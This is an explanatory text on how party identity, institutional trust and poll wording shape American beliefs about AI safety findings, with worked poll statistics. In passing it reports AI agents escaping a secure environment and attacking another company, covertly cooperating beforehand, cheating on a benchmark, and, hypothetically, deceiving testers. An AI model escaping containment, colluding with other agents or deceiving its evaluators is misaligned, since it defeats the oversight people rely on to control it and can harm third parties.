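# How party identity and distrust affect belief in AI safety research

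## What has to be believed before AI safety research changes anyone's mind

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. AI companies, universities, government institutes and nonprofit groups do this research and publish tests of AI models, accounts of incidents, forecasts and warnings. The American public is split by party on several scientific questions, especially climate change and vaccines, and often distrusts the companies, agencies and scientists who report these results. How people respond to a result therefore depends on their politics and their trust as well as on the evidence.

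### What the research produces

A *finding* is a specific claim from this research, rather than a general worry about AI. Some findings are much easier to check than others.

Model tests are probably the easiest to check. Researchers give an AI model a series of tasks and record what it does, and another team with access to the same models can repeat the test. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. A new benchmark in September 2026 measures how often models cheat. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described it in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

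An incident report describes something that went wrong in practice. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a supposedly secure environment inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A month later, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the agents had cooperated with one another before the attack. Much of the evidence in a case like this is in the developer's own records, so outsiders depend on what it releases.

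Forecasts are even harder to check. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Nobody can check that estimate now, and a single outcome in ten years would not show whether it was right.

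The best-known expert warning about AI is a single sentence from 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers, executives and investors. The signers called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) reprints the sentence to criticize it. The warning combines a factual claim, that extinction is possible, with a judgment about what deserves attention first, and evidence bears directly only on the factual claim.

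### Five separate beliefs

Someone who wants a new law after hearing about the Hugging Face attack usually believes five things: that AI is dangerous, that the report of the attack is correct, that whoever reported it is honest and competent, that the matter is urgent, and that the law is justified. Pollsters often ask about one of these beliefs, and commentators treat the answer as if it covered the others.

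Carol, an invented respondent, is 61, keeps the books for a plumbing firm in Ohio, and describes herself as an independent who leans Republican. A pollster reaches her in October 2026.

| Belief | A question that measures it | Carol's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | Could AI do serious harm? | Yes. She thinks first of scams, and of her grandson's chatbot. |
| The finding is correct | Did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face? | Yes. Why would OpenAI make that up about its own product? |
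| The source is honest and competent | Do you trust AI companies to tell the public about risks? | They know their business. She doesn't trust them to be straight about it. |
| The matter is urgent | Which problems should Congress deal with first? | Prices, then health care. AI is somewhere further down. |
| The policy is justified | Should Congress ban the development of superintelligence? | No. She would make companies pay for the damage they do. |

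In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that, Newton reports, would ban companies from developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and temporarily pause advanced AI development. A pollster who asked Carol only about this bill would count her as a skeptic about AI risk, even though she thinks AI could do serious harm.

Her answers are consistent with one another. Urgency is a matter of how a problem compares with others, which survey researchers call *salience*, so someone can believe a danger is real and still rank it below many others. Supporting a law also requires believing that it would work, that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and that the agency in charge is competent, none of which a model test can show. Some published writers hold mixed views like Carol's. Lennard, a columnist for the left-wing outlet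 The Intercept, considers the harms of AI, including those from data centers and military uses, real and pressing. She also regards executives' talk of extinction as "highly convenient" for people who would rather not address those harms.

Most readers cannot rerun the benchmark or inspect OpenAI's logs, so their belief in a finding depends heavily on their belief in its source. *Institutional trust* is confidence that a body such as a government, a company or a research group is competent and honest. In their 2025 essay *The Strange New Politics of Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Anthony Mills and Price St. Clair write that modern societies require people to make what the sociologist Anthony Giddens called "faceless commitments" to distant experts whose knowledge is opaque to nearly everyone else.

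People can also consider scientists competent without considering them honest. Mills and St. Clair cite a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which strong majorities of both parties called scientists intelligent, while 80% of Democrats and only 52% of Republicans called them honest. If doubts about AI researchers follow the same pattern, listing the researchers' credentials answers an objection that few of the doubters hold.

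### Party cues, identity and polarization

*Party identification* is the party a person says they belong to or lean towards. US pollsters often count independents who lean to a party with that party, so Carol would appear in the results as a Republican. The *partisan gap* on a question is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a particular answer.

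One way party can shape a belief is through a *party cue*, a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters may use to form their own view. President Trump gave an unusually plain cue in mid-September 2026, when he dismissed the risks of AI as a hoax and attributed efforts to limit the technology to a conspiracy, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). People can follow a cue without being biased. A voter with no time to read about AI may borrow the opinion of a politician who has seemed right about other things.

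*Identity-protective reasoning*, by contrast, means judging evidence by whether accepting it fits the views of one's own group. Rekker (2021), in *The nature and origins of political polarization over science*, traces it to the need to keep one's standing in a group and describes an experiment that demonstrates it. Researchers told some participants that a new technology had made limits on carbon dioxide unnecessary. This has no bearing on whether humans cause climate change, but it made right-wing participants more willing to accept the evidence that humans do, and left-wing participants less willing. Both groups let their view of a policy affect their view of a finding, while Carol keeps those two beliefs separate. Rekker also cites a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many studies, which found that liberals and conservatives were equally biased against information that contradicted their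 attitudes.

*Politicization* is the process by which politicians and parties make a question part of their conflict. *Polarization* is the state in which supporters of different parties hold views far apart on that question. A question can become heavily politicized without becoming polarized. Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, measured versions of the two separately in 6,985 American news stories from the spring of 2020. They counted mentions of politicians to measure politicization, and compared the words surrounding mentions of Democrats with those surrounding mentions of Republicans to measure polarization. Television news mentioned politicians less than newspapers did, but its language was about as polarized.

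Hart and colleagues worry about politicized coverage because people tend to side with the politicians they trust and reject experts who disagree. They do not regard politicization as bad in itself, since coverage of politicians uniting against a danger would also score high on it. Their claim about how people respond rests on earlier research, as their own data cover news stories and do not measure what readers went on to believe.

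People can also disagree without being polarized by party. Suppose half of all Democrats and half of all Republicans expected AI to end civilization, and everyone else thought it harmless. Opinion would be about as divided as possible, but there would be no partisan gap. Rekker calls this spread of opinion "divergence" and uses "polarization" only for alignment, the degree to which party or ideology determines a person's position.

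By the autumn of 2026, politicians had taken up AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described a niche policy debate turning into a wedge issue. But politicians had not divided neatly along party lines. Days before the president spoke of a hoax, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless".

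### When distrust is reasonable

A partisan gap shows that two groups answer differently, but not which group, if either, has read the evidence better. For example, according to figures in Mills and St. Clair, trust in scientists fell by 10 points among Republicans between 2018 and 2021 and rose by 11 among Democrats, so about half of the widening came from Democrats becoming more trusting. In the 1970s, Republicans had more confidence in scientists than Democrats did.

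A little arithmetic shows how a gap can open with nobody reasoning badly. Ana and Ben both think there is a 20% chance that a certain AI model deceives its testers. The company that built it then reports that it does. Ana assumes the company would report deception 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes her to

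(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%.

Ben suspects that frightening stories bring in investors, and that the company would report deception 80% of the time even if there were none. Replacing 0.1 with 0.8 in the calculation puts his estimate at about 22%, barely above where he began. The two started with the same estimate, heard the same report and used the same rule, so they differ only about the company's motives. If people like Ben are more common in one party, a pollster will find a partisan gap. According to Rekker, critics have similarly objected that rational updating could explain some results of experiments that seemed to show conservatives resisting evidence more than liberals.

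Ben has some reason to be suspicious. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which warns that AI could threaten human existence, raised more than $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial share sale on record. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, takes the warnings seriously but still calls AI companies "flawed messengers" that can be accused of marketing, shifting blame and seeking rules that suit themselves.

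The same distrust appears at both ends of politics. On the left, Lennard observes that the people profiting from the AI boom would likely also profit from spending on AI safety. On the right, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation in protest had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The critics have interests too. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying attacks on people who warn about AI.

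If a source stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to discount the claim, though it does not make the claim false. It is no reason to discount an admission that goes against the source's interest. *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026), a company founder's case against the warnings about AI, relies on this distinction. Messer says most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous" because the danger makes them important. He then cites research by Anthropic's own economists, who found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, and treats it as especially telling because it came from Anthropic.

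It is hard to decide which reports count as admissions. A claim that future models will be frighteningly powerful may well attract investors. A report that a company's agents have broken into another firm also invites a Senate investigation, so it would be an odd way to advertise. Outside checks help but have limits. Anthropic hired the research organization METR to investigate break-ins by its own models, which is better than investigating alone, but the company still chose its investigator. Someone who rejects every report, alarming or reassuring, whether it helps or hurts the company, is no longer judging reports by the company's interests.

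### The American setting, 2025 to 2026

The second Trump administration began in 2025 with a deregulatory approach to AI. The White House site *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* presents AI as a race for "global dominance" and lists a December 2025 order aimed at state AI laws. The approach shifted in June 2026, when a new order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Public alarm followed in September. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Sacks questioned, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew 159 million views, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) relays one explanation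 for the post's reach, which is that the Hugging Face attack had given people a tangible example when many were already uneasy about data centers and jobs. Trump's talk of a hoax came within days, but on September 29 his administration announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) notes that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 3 midterms and take control in January 2027. On December 3 the administration and the companies set the first deadlines under their nonbinding accord, including one for hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Any AI law the new Congress passes will still face Trump's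 veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

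## Reading a partisan gap in a poll

Claims about whether AI risk is a partisan issue usually rest on polls, and polls from 2026 support both answers. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". In its University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, between 84% and 87% of Democrats, Republicans and independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. By contrast, in a September 2026 poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

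Six checks help a reader decide what a figure like these can support.

1. Find the exact question, with its answer options and anything the pollster told people before asking it.
2. Decide which of the five beliefs it measures: danger, finding, source, urgency or policy.
3. Check who counts as a Democrat or a Republican, and especially where the pollster put independents who lean to a party.
4. Work out the uncertainty of the gap, which is larger than the poll's margin of error.
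5. Look for earlier answers to the same question in the same words.
6. Find out who paid for the poll.

### The question and the belief it measures

In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults a long series of questions about AI. Although the same people answered every question, the partisan gap ranged from 3 to 65 points (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

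| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for medical research | 56% | 59% | 3 |
| AI will be bad for the United States | 47% | 35% | 12 |
| AI will be bad for household utility costs | 45% | 29% | 16 |
| AI will be bad for the economy | 47% | 27% | 20 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Donald Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 |

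The question about Harris and Trump has little to do with AI. When Annenberg asked which of them would have handled inflation better, 84% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans chose Harris. Someone could quote the bottom row of the table to argue that Americans are hopelessly divided over AI, or the top row to argue the opposite.

Differences in answer options also make polls harder to compare. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly in a February 2026 poll by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a figure of 64% from a late September poll by the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked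 a speed. Among Pew's respondents who picked a speed, 75% said "too quickly". The two polls are therefore just as compatible with a fall in concern as with no change.

It is also hard to tell which belief "too fast" expresses. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the poll, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch says his main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brings up the film *Terminator*. These are different reasons to think AI is dangerous. People who say AI is moving too fast presumably also want it to slow down, so the answer partly expresses a policy preference.

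In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sensibly be in either group, so the answer is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. More people said they worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

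Quinnipiac's 73% is a national figure, so it doesn't show whether the parties differ. If everyone belonged to one of two equally sized parties, 73% overall could mean 73% of each party, or 93% of one and 53% of the other.

### Who counts as a Democrat or a Republican

Different polls would put Carol, the independent from Ohio who leans Republican, in different groups. Pew and AP-NORC would count her as a Republican. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, would probably count her as an independent. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, lists 305 independents, or about 30%, which is far too many if leaners had been counted with the parties. Annenberg's report has only 115 independents out of 1,330, so it would most likely count her as a Republican.

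Some pollsters do not use party at all. In mid-September 2026 the London company Public First polled 2,064 adults for the news outlet POLITICO. Coverage of the poll, such as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), compares people who voted for Harris in 2024 with people who voted for Trump. That comparison leaves out anyone who did not vote or voted for somebody else. In the AIPI poll, 245 of the 1,007 likely voters fell into one of those two groups.

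Counting independents who lean toward a party as members of that party can change the partisan gap even if everyone's answers stay the same. YouGov reports independents as a separate group, and 45% of them called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans. Suppose, for illustration, that YouGov interviewed 450 Democrats and 450 Republicans, that another 150 independents leaned toward each party, and that the leaners answered like independents in general. Counting the leaners as party members would lower the Democratic figure to 51% and raise the Republican figure to 33%, shrinking the gap from 24 points to 18.

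In Annenberg's first report on its early 2026 survey, 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the country, a gap of 12 points. *AI W38 Topline* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), a later report on the same 1,330 interviews, has party groups of slightly different sizes and gives the shares as 45% and 38%, a gap of 7 points.

### How uncertain the gap is

A poll's margin of error usually applies to a percentage for the whole sample. The gap between two parties is less certain, because each party's figure comes from only part of the sample and the errors in both figures affect the gap.

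Some pollsters publish a margin for each party, and then the arithmetic is easy. In a poll of 2,596 adults in April 2026, AP-NORC (2026) gave a margin of 2.6 points for everyone, 3.8 for Democrats and 4.3 for Republicans. To get the margin for the gap, square the two party margins, add them and take the square root:

√(3.8² + 4.3²) ≈ 5.7 points

A 5-point gap in that poll could easily be due to chance, even though it is nearly twice the margin of error a newspaper would print.

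If the pollster gives only the number of people in each group, start from the standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary from one random sample to another. For a gap between Democrats and Republicans it is

√( *p*D(1 − *p*D)/*n*D + *p*R(1 − *p*R)/*n*R )

where *p* is the share of a party giving the answer and *n* is the number of its supporters in the sample. Pollsters also weight their samples, counting some people more heavily so that the whole resembles the population, and this makes results less precise. The *design effect* is the factor by which weighting increases the variance. Multiply the standard error by its square root, and then by 1.96 to get the usual 95% margin.

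Annenberg publishes everything this needs. Its first report has 646 Democrats, 519 Republicans and a design effect of 1.68, so for the 12-point gap the calculation is

√(0.47 × 0.53/646 + 0.35 × 0.65/519) × √1.68 ≈ 0.037

The standard error is 3.7 points and the margin of error about 7.3, which puts the true gap between 5 and 19 points, a wide range that excludes zero. The later report's figures (45% of 654 Democrats and 38% of 510 Republicans) come from the same interviews, with respondents sorted differently. With the same design effect, they give a gap of only 7 points and a margin of 7.4, so the true gap could be zero.

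For YouGov's September poll the group sizes have to be assumed. The version of the poll limited to registered voters, The Economist/YouGov (2026), covers 1,401 people, so 450 in each party is a reasonable guess. Borrowing Annenberg's design effect as well gives

√(0.53 × 0.47/450 + 0.29 × 0.71/450) × √1.68 ≈ 0.041

and a margin of about 8 points, so the true gap probably lies between 16 and 32. The guess about group sizes hardly matters here. With only 225 people in each party the margin would be about 11 points, still less than half the gap.

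Different pollsters' margins of error may not be directly comparable. POLITICO's poll has a margin of 2.2 points, while AP-NORC's September poll has one of 2.9, even though AP-NORC interviewed slightly more people (2,140). POLITICO's figure matches the textbook formula for a simple random sample of 2,064, with no adjustment for weighting, so AP-NORC's larger margin is more realistic. No margin of error accounts for misleading wording or the chance that people who join online survey panels differ from people who don't.

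### Pew's series from 2021 to 2026

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question measures mood but not its intensity, so someone who is very concerned and very excited gives the same answer as someone who feels a little of each. It also doesn't mention catastrophe. Still, Pew has repeated it for years and published the results by party, which makes it useful for seeing how each party's answers change.

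The question's wording has been constant only since December 2022. In November 2021, the interviewers first explained that AI programs learn to do things people do, such as recognizing speech or pictures, and then asked about "computer programs" (Pew Research Center, 2026, footnote). The change in wording may not have mattered much, since 37% of adults were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% a year later. The big rise, to 52% in the summer of 2023, came with no change in the question.

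Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2021 and 2023. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, put Democratic concern at 31% in 2021. The national figure was 37%, so Republican concern must have been in the 40s. In 2023 it was 59% among Republicans and 46% among Democrats, a gap of 13 points. In June 2025 it was 50% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats, which is a statistical tie because a sample of 5,023 gives the gap a margin of error of roughly three or four points. Pew counts leaners with the parties throughout this analysis.

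Between 2023 and 2025, the national figure for concern about AI barely changed, going from 52% to 50%. Over the same period, concern fell 9 points among Republicans and rose 5 points among Democrats, which the national figure alone doesn't show. Part of either shift could come from people changing parties rather than changing their minds about AI.

Pew asked the question again in June 2026 and found 52% of adults more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks that result down by age but not by party, so the published party trend ends in 2025, when the two parties were tied. It would be a mistake to cite that tie as evidence about the autumn of 2026, or to describe worry about AI as naturally Democratic, since Republicans were well ahead of Democrats in concern in 2023.

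### Who paid

Eom and colleagues report funding from their own university, the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute for Research. As far as the report shows, none of them sells AI or campaigns about it. AIPI, by contrast, wants tighter rules for AI and publishes polls about it. A sponsor like that can ask only the questions likely to produce answers it favors, or release only the favorable answers. However, AIPI publishes 82 pages of detailed results from its June poll, so others can check for themselves.

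*Trump and AI* (2026), a single page of results from 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, names no sponsor. It reports that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI. That may well be right, since other pollsters have found similar majorities for caution. But "safety" and "innovation" both sound good, and the question mentions no drawback to either. If the sample included about 350 people from each party, which is a guess, the 7-point gap would also be within the margin of error after weighting. The poll shows at most that large majorities of both parties prefer the word "safety".

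### Why the polls disagree

The table lists the main results by interview date. Each question comes closest to measuring the belief that AI is dangerous, although the phrase "too quickly" is also partly about policy.

| Poll and interview dates | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Wisconsin, in Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | At least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
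| The same | In the top two categories of risk | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Bad for the United States | 47% | 35% | 12 |
| YouGov (2026), May 29–June 1 | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| POLITICO, in The Express Tribune, September 13–15 | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| YouGov, September 18–21 | Risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
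| AP-NORC, in Labow, September 24–28 | Developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Democrats and Republicans in Wisconsin gave similar answers even without counting the 37% of respondents who called AI "somewhat" risky, an answer almost anyone could agree with. The headline figures of 84% to 87% include those respondents, but the share in the top two categories alone was 48.7% among Democrats and 47.0% among Republicans. POLITICO's poll also suggests that strong answers are not always more partisan. Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity "almost certain", and the 10-point gap came from people who saw a lesser risk. YouGov's choice of "very serious" may have widened its gap, but the strength of the answer cannot explain the whole difference from Wisconsin.

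The poll's wording probably explains more of the gap. Before asking anything, Eom and colleagues showed respondents a description of AI whose examples began with self-driving cars, apps that recognize faces in photos, and services that recommend music, and ended with medical research and military uses. They then asked how risky AI "will be" for society, which invites people to think about what might go wrong. Calling a risk "very serious" also means judging how much it matters, which politicians were arguing about by September 2026.

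The Wisconsin report also shows why it is worth reading tables rather than summaries. The summary puts the share who think AI will be beneficial for society at 84.2% of Republicans and 74.1% of Democrats, a gap of 10 points, but the tables show 75.6% and 75.5%. The 84.2% matches the Republican figure for risk, so somebody presumably copied the wrong number.

The date of the interviews also matters. Eom and colleagues published in June 2026 but finished interviewing in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and eleven months before the president called AI risks a hoax. Their result is good evidence that the parties agreed at the time of the interviews, but weak evidence about what they thought a year later.

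Two questions about the speed of AI can be compared more closely because their wording is nearly the same. At the start of June 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Near the end of September, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. The gap was 17 points wider in the AP-NORC poll, mostly because fewer Republicans held this view. The margin of error is about 8 points for YouGov's gap (again assuming 450 people in each party) and about 6 for AP-NORC's, which makes it about 10 for the change, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the pollsters also recruit respondents differently, and AP-NORC counts leaners with the parties, which would normally make its gap smaller.

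The gap predates September. Annenberg had already found Democrats gloomier than Republicans in early 2026, by 12 points or 7. Around the same time, Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI use was moving too fast. The best reading is that the parties were about level in 2025, Democrats became the more worried party during 2026, and the gap probably widened between June and September. How much it widened is uncertain, because none of these comparisons keeps both the pollster and the question the same.

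Even in late September, the parties agreed on a good deal. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and about eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important. Protecting workers was about as popular. Despite the 22-point gap on speed, 54% of Republicans and about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly, so this was the majority view in both parties. In YouGov's poll, by contrast, most Democrats called the risks very serious, but only a minority of Republicans did.

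Agreement about human control also warrants some caution. It is hard to imagine a respondent who wants AI to escape human control, and respondents did not have to give anything up to support it. When AP-NORC asked about competing goals, the parties differed. Republicans were more likely to value economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to value limiting harm to the environment.

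### Agreeing about the danger and disagreeing about China

In POLITICO's September poll, a clear majority of Trump voters saw a danger from advanced AI, but they only narrowly favored pausing its development. In the poll, 63% of all respondents and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Public First then asked whether AI was already good enough and development should pause, or whether companies should keep building because of the benefits. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%.

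Agreement is even harder when the question involves China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes POLITICO's finding that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Many, particularly Trump's voters, wanted to keep the American lead. People can consistently want this and still fear AI. A voter may think that AI could destroy humanity and also that China would build it if the United States stopped. That voter would expect an American pause to give up the lead without reducing the danger.

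An earlier POLITICO poll found a division among Trump voters that a single figure for "Republicans" would have hidden. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*, a May 2026 report, separates those who identify with his MAGA movement from those who don't. Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 54% wanted AI to be safe and well regulated even if China developed it faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing to beat China even if that meant fewer safeguards.

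Whether a poll question mentions China matters less than whether it says caution means falling behind. In December 2025 Fox News found that eight in ten voters favored careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The question mentioned China only as a reason for speed and did not say that careful development meant falling behind. POLITICO's May question said outright that safety meant falling behind, and Trump voters' support for it was much lower. But stating the loss doesn't always split voters evenly. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of voters still chose stricter rules when made to weigh safety against the American lead. Anyone citing a poll on this trade-off should quote both options in full, because whether most voters favor caution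 can depend on the wording.

### Few polls ask about a finding

The results in the table come from questions about AI in general, and none of them measures whether people believe AI safety research. YouGov's 29% therefore does not show that Republicans reject what researchers have found.

Eom and colleagues come closest to asking about a research finding. Their survey covered *hallucination*, the well-documented tendency of AI systems to produce false statements that sound right. Of the respondents, 65.6% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, and 74.4% agreed that it might be wrong even when its answer sounds definitive. Another 67.6% disagreed that an AI connected to the internet would never make things up. Respondents were less sure about causes. While 48.7% disagreed that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way, 36.4% neither agreed nor disagreed.

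The report does not split these answers by party, so they cannot show whether Democrats and Republicans differ. Hallucination is also an unusually easy finding to believe. More than half of the respondents (53.3%) said an AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real, so they could rely on their own experience. Hardly anyone has first-hand experience to rely on when they read that a model deceived its testers or that agents cooperated before an attack.

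POLITICO's pollsters asked whether an expert warning was sincere, not whether it was correct. About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone believe it, and 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful. Later that month, Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Evidently many people think these executives are sincere about the danger but still don't trust them. Trust in regulators is a separate question, and Pew's figures show that Democrats have recently become more skeptical of regulators than Republicans are.

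A poll question about a finding would have to name the finding. For the Hugging Face attack, a pollster could ask whether it is true that AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company's computers, with "true", "false" and "I haven't heard enough to say" as the options. Many people will not have followed the story, and without the last option their guesses would look like beliefs. The pollster could then ask the same people how dangerous AI is and whether they support a particular law. If Republicans and Democrats gave the same answer about the attack but different answers about the law, their disagreement would be about policy. If they already differed about the attack, the pollster would next need to find out whether they had heard different accounts of it or trusted different people to report it.

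## Finding out what causes the gap

In late September 2026, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. There are four main explanations for a gap like this. Republicans may be taking cues from party leaders who play down the danger. The parties may hold different values, for example about economic growth or regulation. Their supporters also differ in education, jobs and age. Finally, Democrats and Republicans may disagree about who will gain or lose from AI.

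The cause of the gap matters to anyone presenting a finding. Explaining a model test more simply might narrow a gap caused by differences in schooling, but it would do little to narrow one caused by loyalty to the president.

### What to look for

Any of these explanations could account for a single pair of percentages, but they predict different results in other data.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
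|---|---|---|
| Party cues | The gap opens or reverses after party leaders take positions, mostly among people who follow politics. In experiments, people's answers move when they learn where their leader stands. | The gap was there before leaders said anything, or is just as wide among people who never heard them. |
| Values | The gap is steady for years, and left and right differ in the same way in other countries. People with the same values give similar answers whatever their party. | The gap reverses within a few years, or people's values barely predict their answers. |
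| Who belongs to each party | The gap nearly disappears when researchers compare Democrats and Republicans with the same education, occupation and age. | The gap survives that comparison, or changes much faster than the parties' membership. |
| Gains and losses | The parties expect different winners and losers, and the gap shrinks among people with the same expectations. | Both parties expect the same winners and losers but worry to different degrees. |

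More than one explanation can be right, and they can overlap. Carol, the bookkeeper from Ohio, might think her grandson will lose a job to AI because a politician she likes said so. Her belief is about who loses from AI, but it also came from a political cue. Researchers who compared her only with people who shared her expectation about jobs would unknowingly remove part of the cue's effect.

### Education, jobs and age

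Differences in who belongs to each party can account for an entire partisan gap. Bloom and Makridis (2026) found this in *The Politics of AI*, a study of who uses AI at work. They used 34,749 responses from 17,369 American workers in a Gallup panel, collected in 2024 and 2025. They assigned independents to the party they had most recently named and dropped people who had only ever called themselves independent.

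In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at least a few times a week. Over the whole period, the gap averaged 4.8 percentage points. When the researchers compared people with the same level of education, the gap fell to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When they also held occupation, industry, state, age and other characteristics constant, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to be frequent users.

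The effect of education is easy to reconstruct. College graduates made up 57% of the Democrats and 30% of the Republicans, and they were 16.2 points more likely to use AI often than people who had never been to college. People with some college made up 23% of the Democrats and 30% of the Republicans, and were 5.3 points more likely. Education therefore contributed

(0.57 − 0.30) × 16.2 + (0.23 − 0.30) × 5.3 ≈ 4.0 points

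of the 4.8-point gap, which leaves the 0.8 that the researchers found.

This result concerns using AI rather than fearing it, so it does not explain the gap of autumn 2026. But by the same arithmetic, education could explain only a small part of that gap. Suppose college graduates were 20 points more likely than everyone else to say AI was developing too quickly. Given the 27-point difference in graduate shares in the Gallup panel, education would account for 0.27 × 20, or about 5 of AP-NORC's 22 points. To explain all 22, graduates and non-graduates would have to differ by about 81 points.

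Other characteristics could explain a little more of the gap. Men made up 60% of the Republicans in the panel and 46% of the Democrats, so a 20-point difference between men and women would account for about 3 points of the gap between the parties. The panel covers only workers aged 25 to 65, and the shares among all adults would differ somewhat, but not by enough for differences in the parties' makeup to explain the gap.

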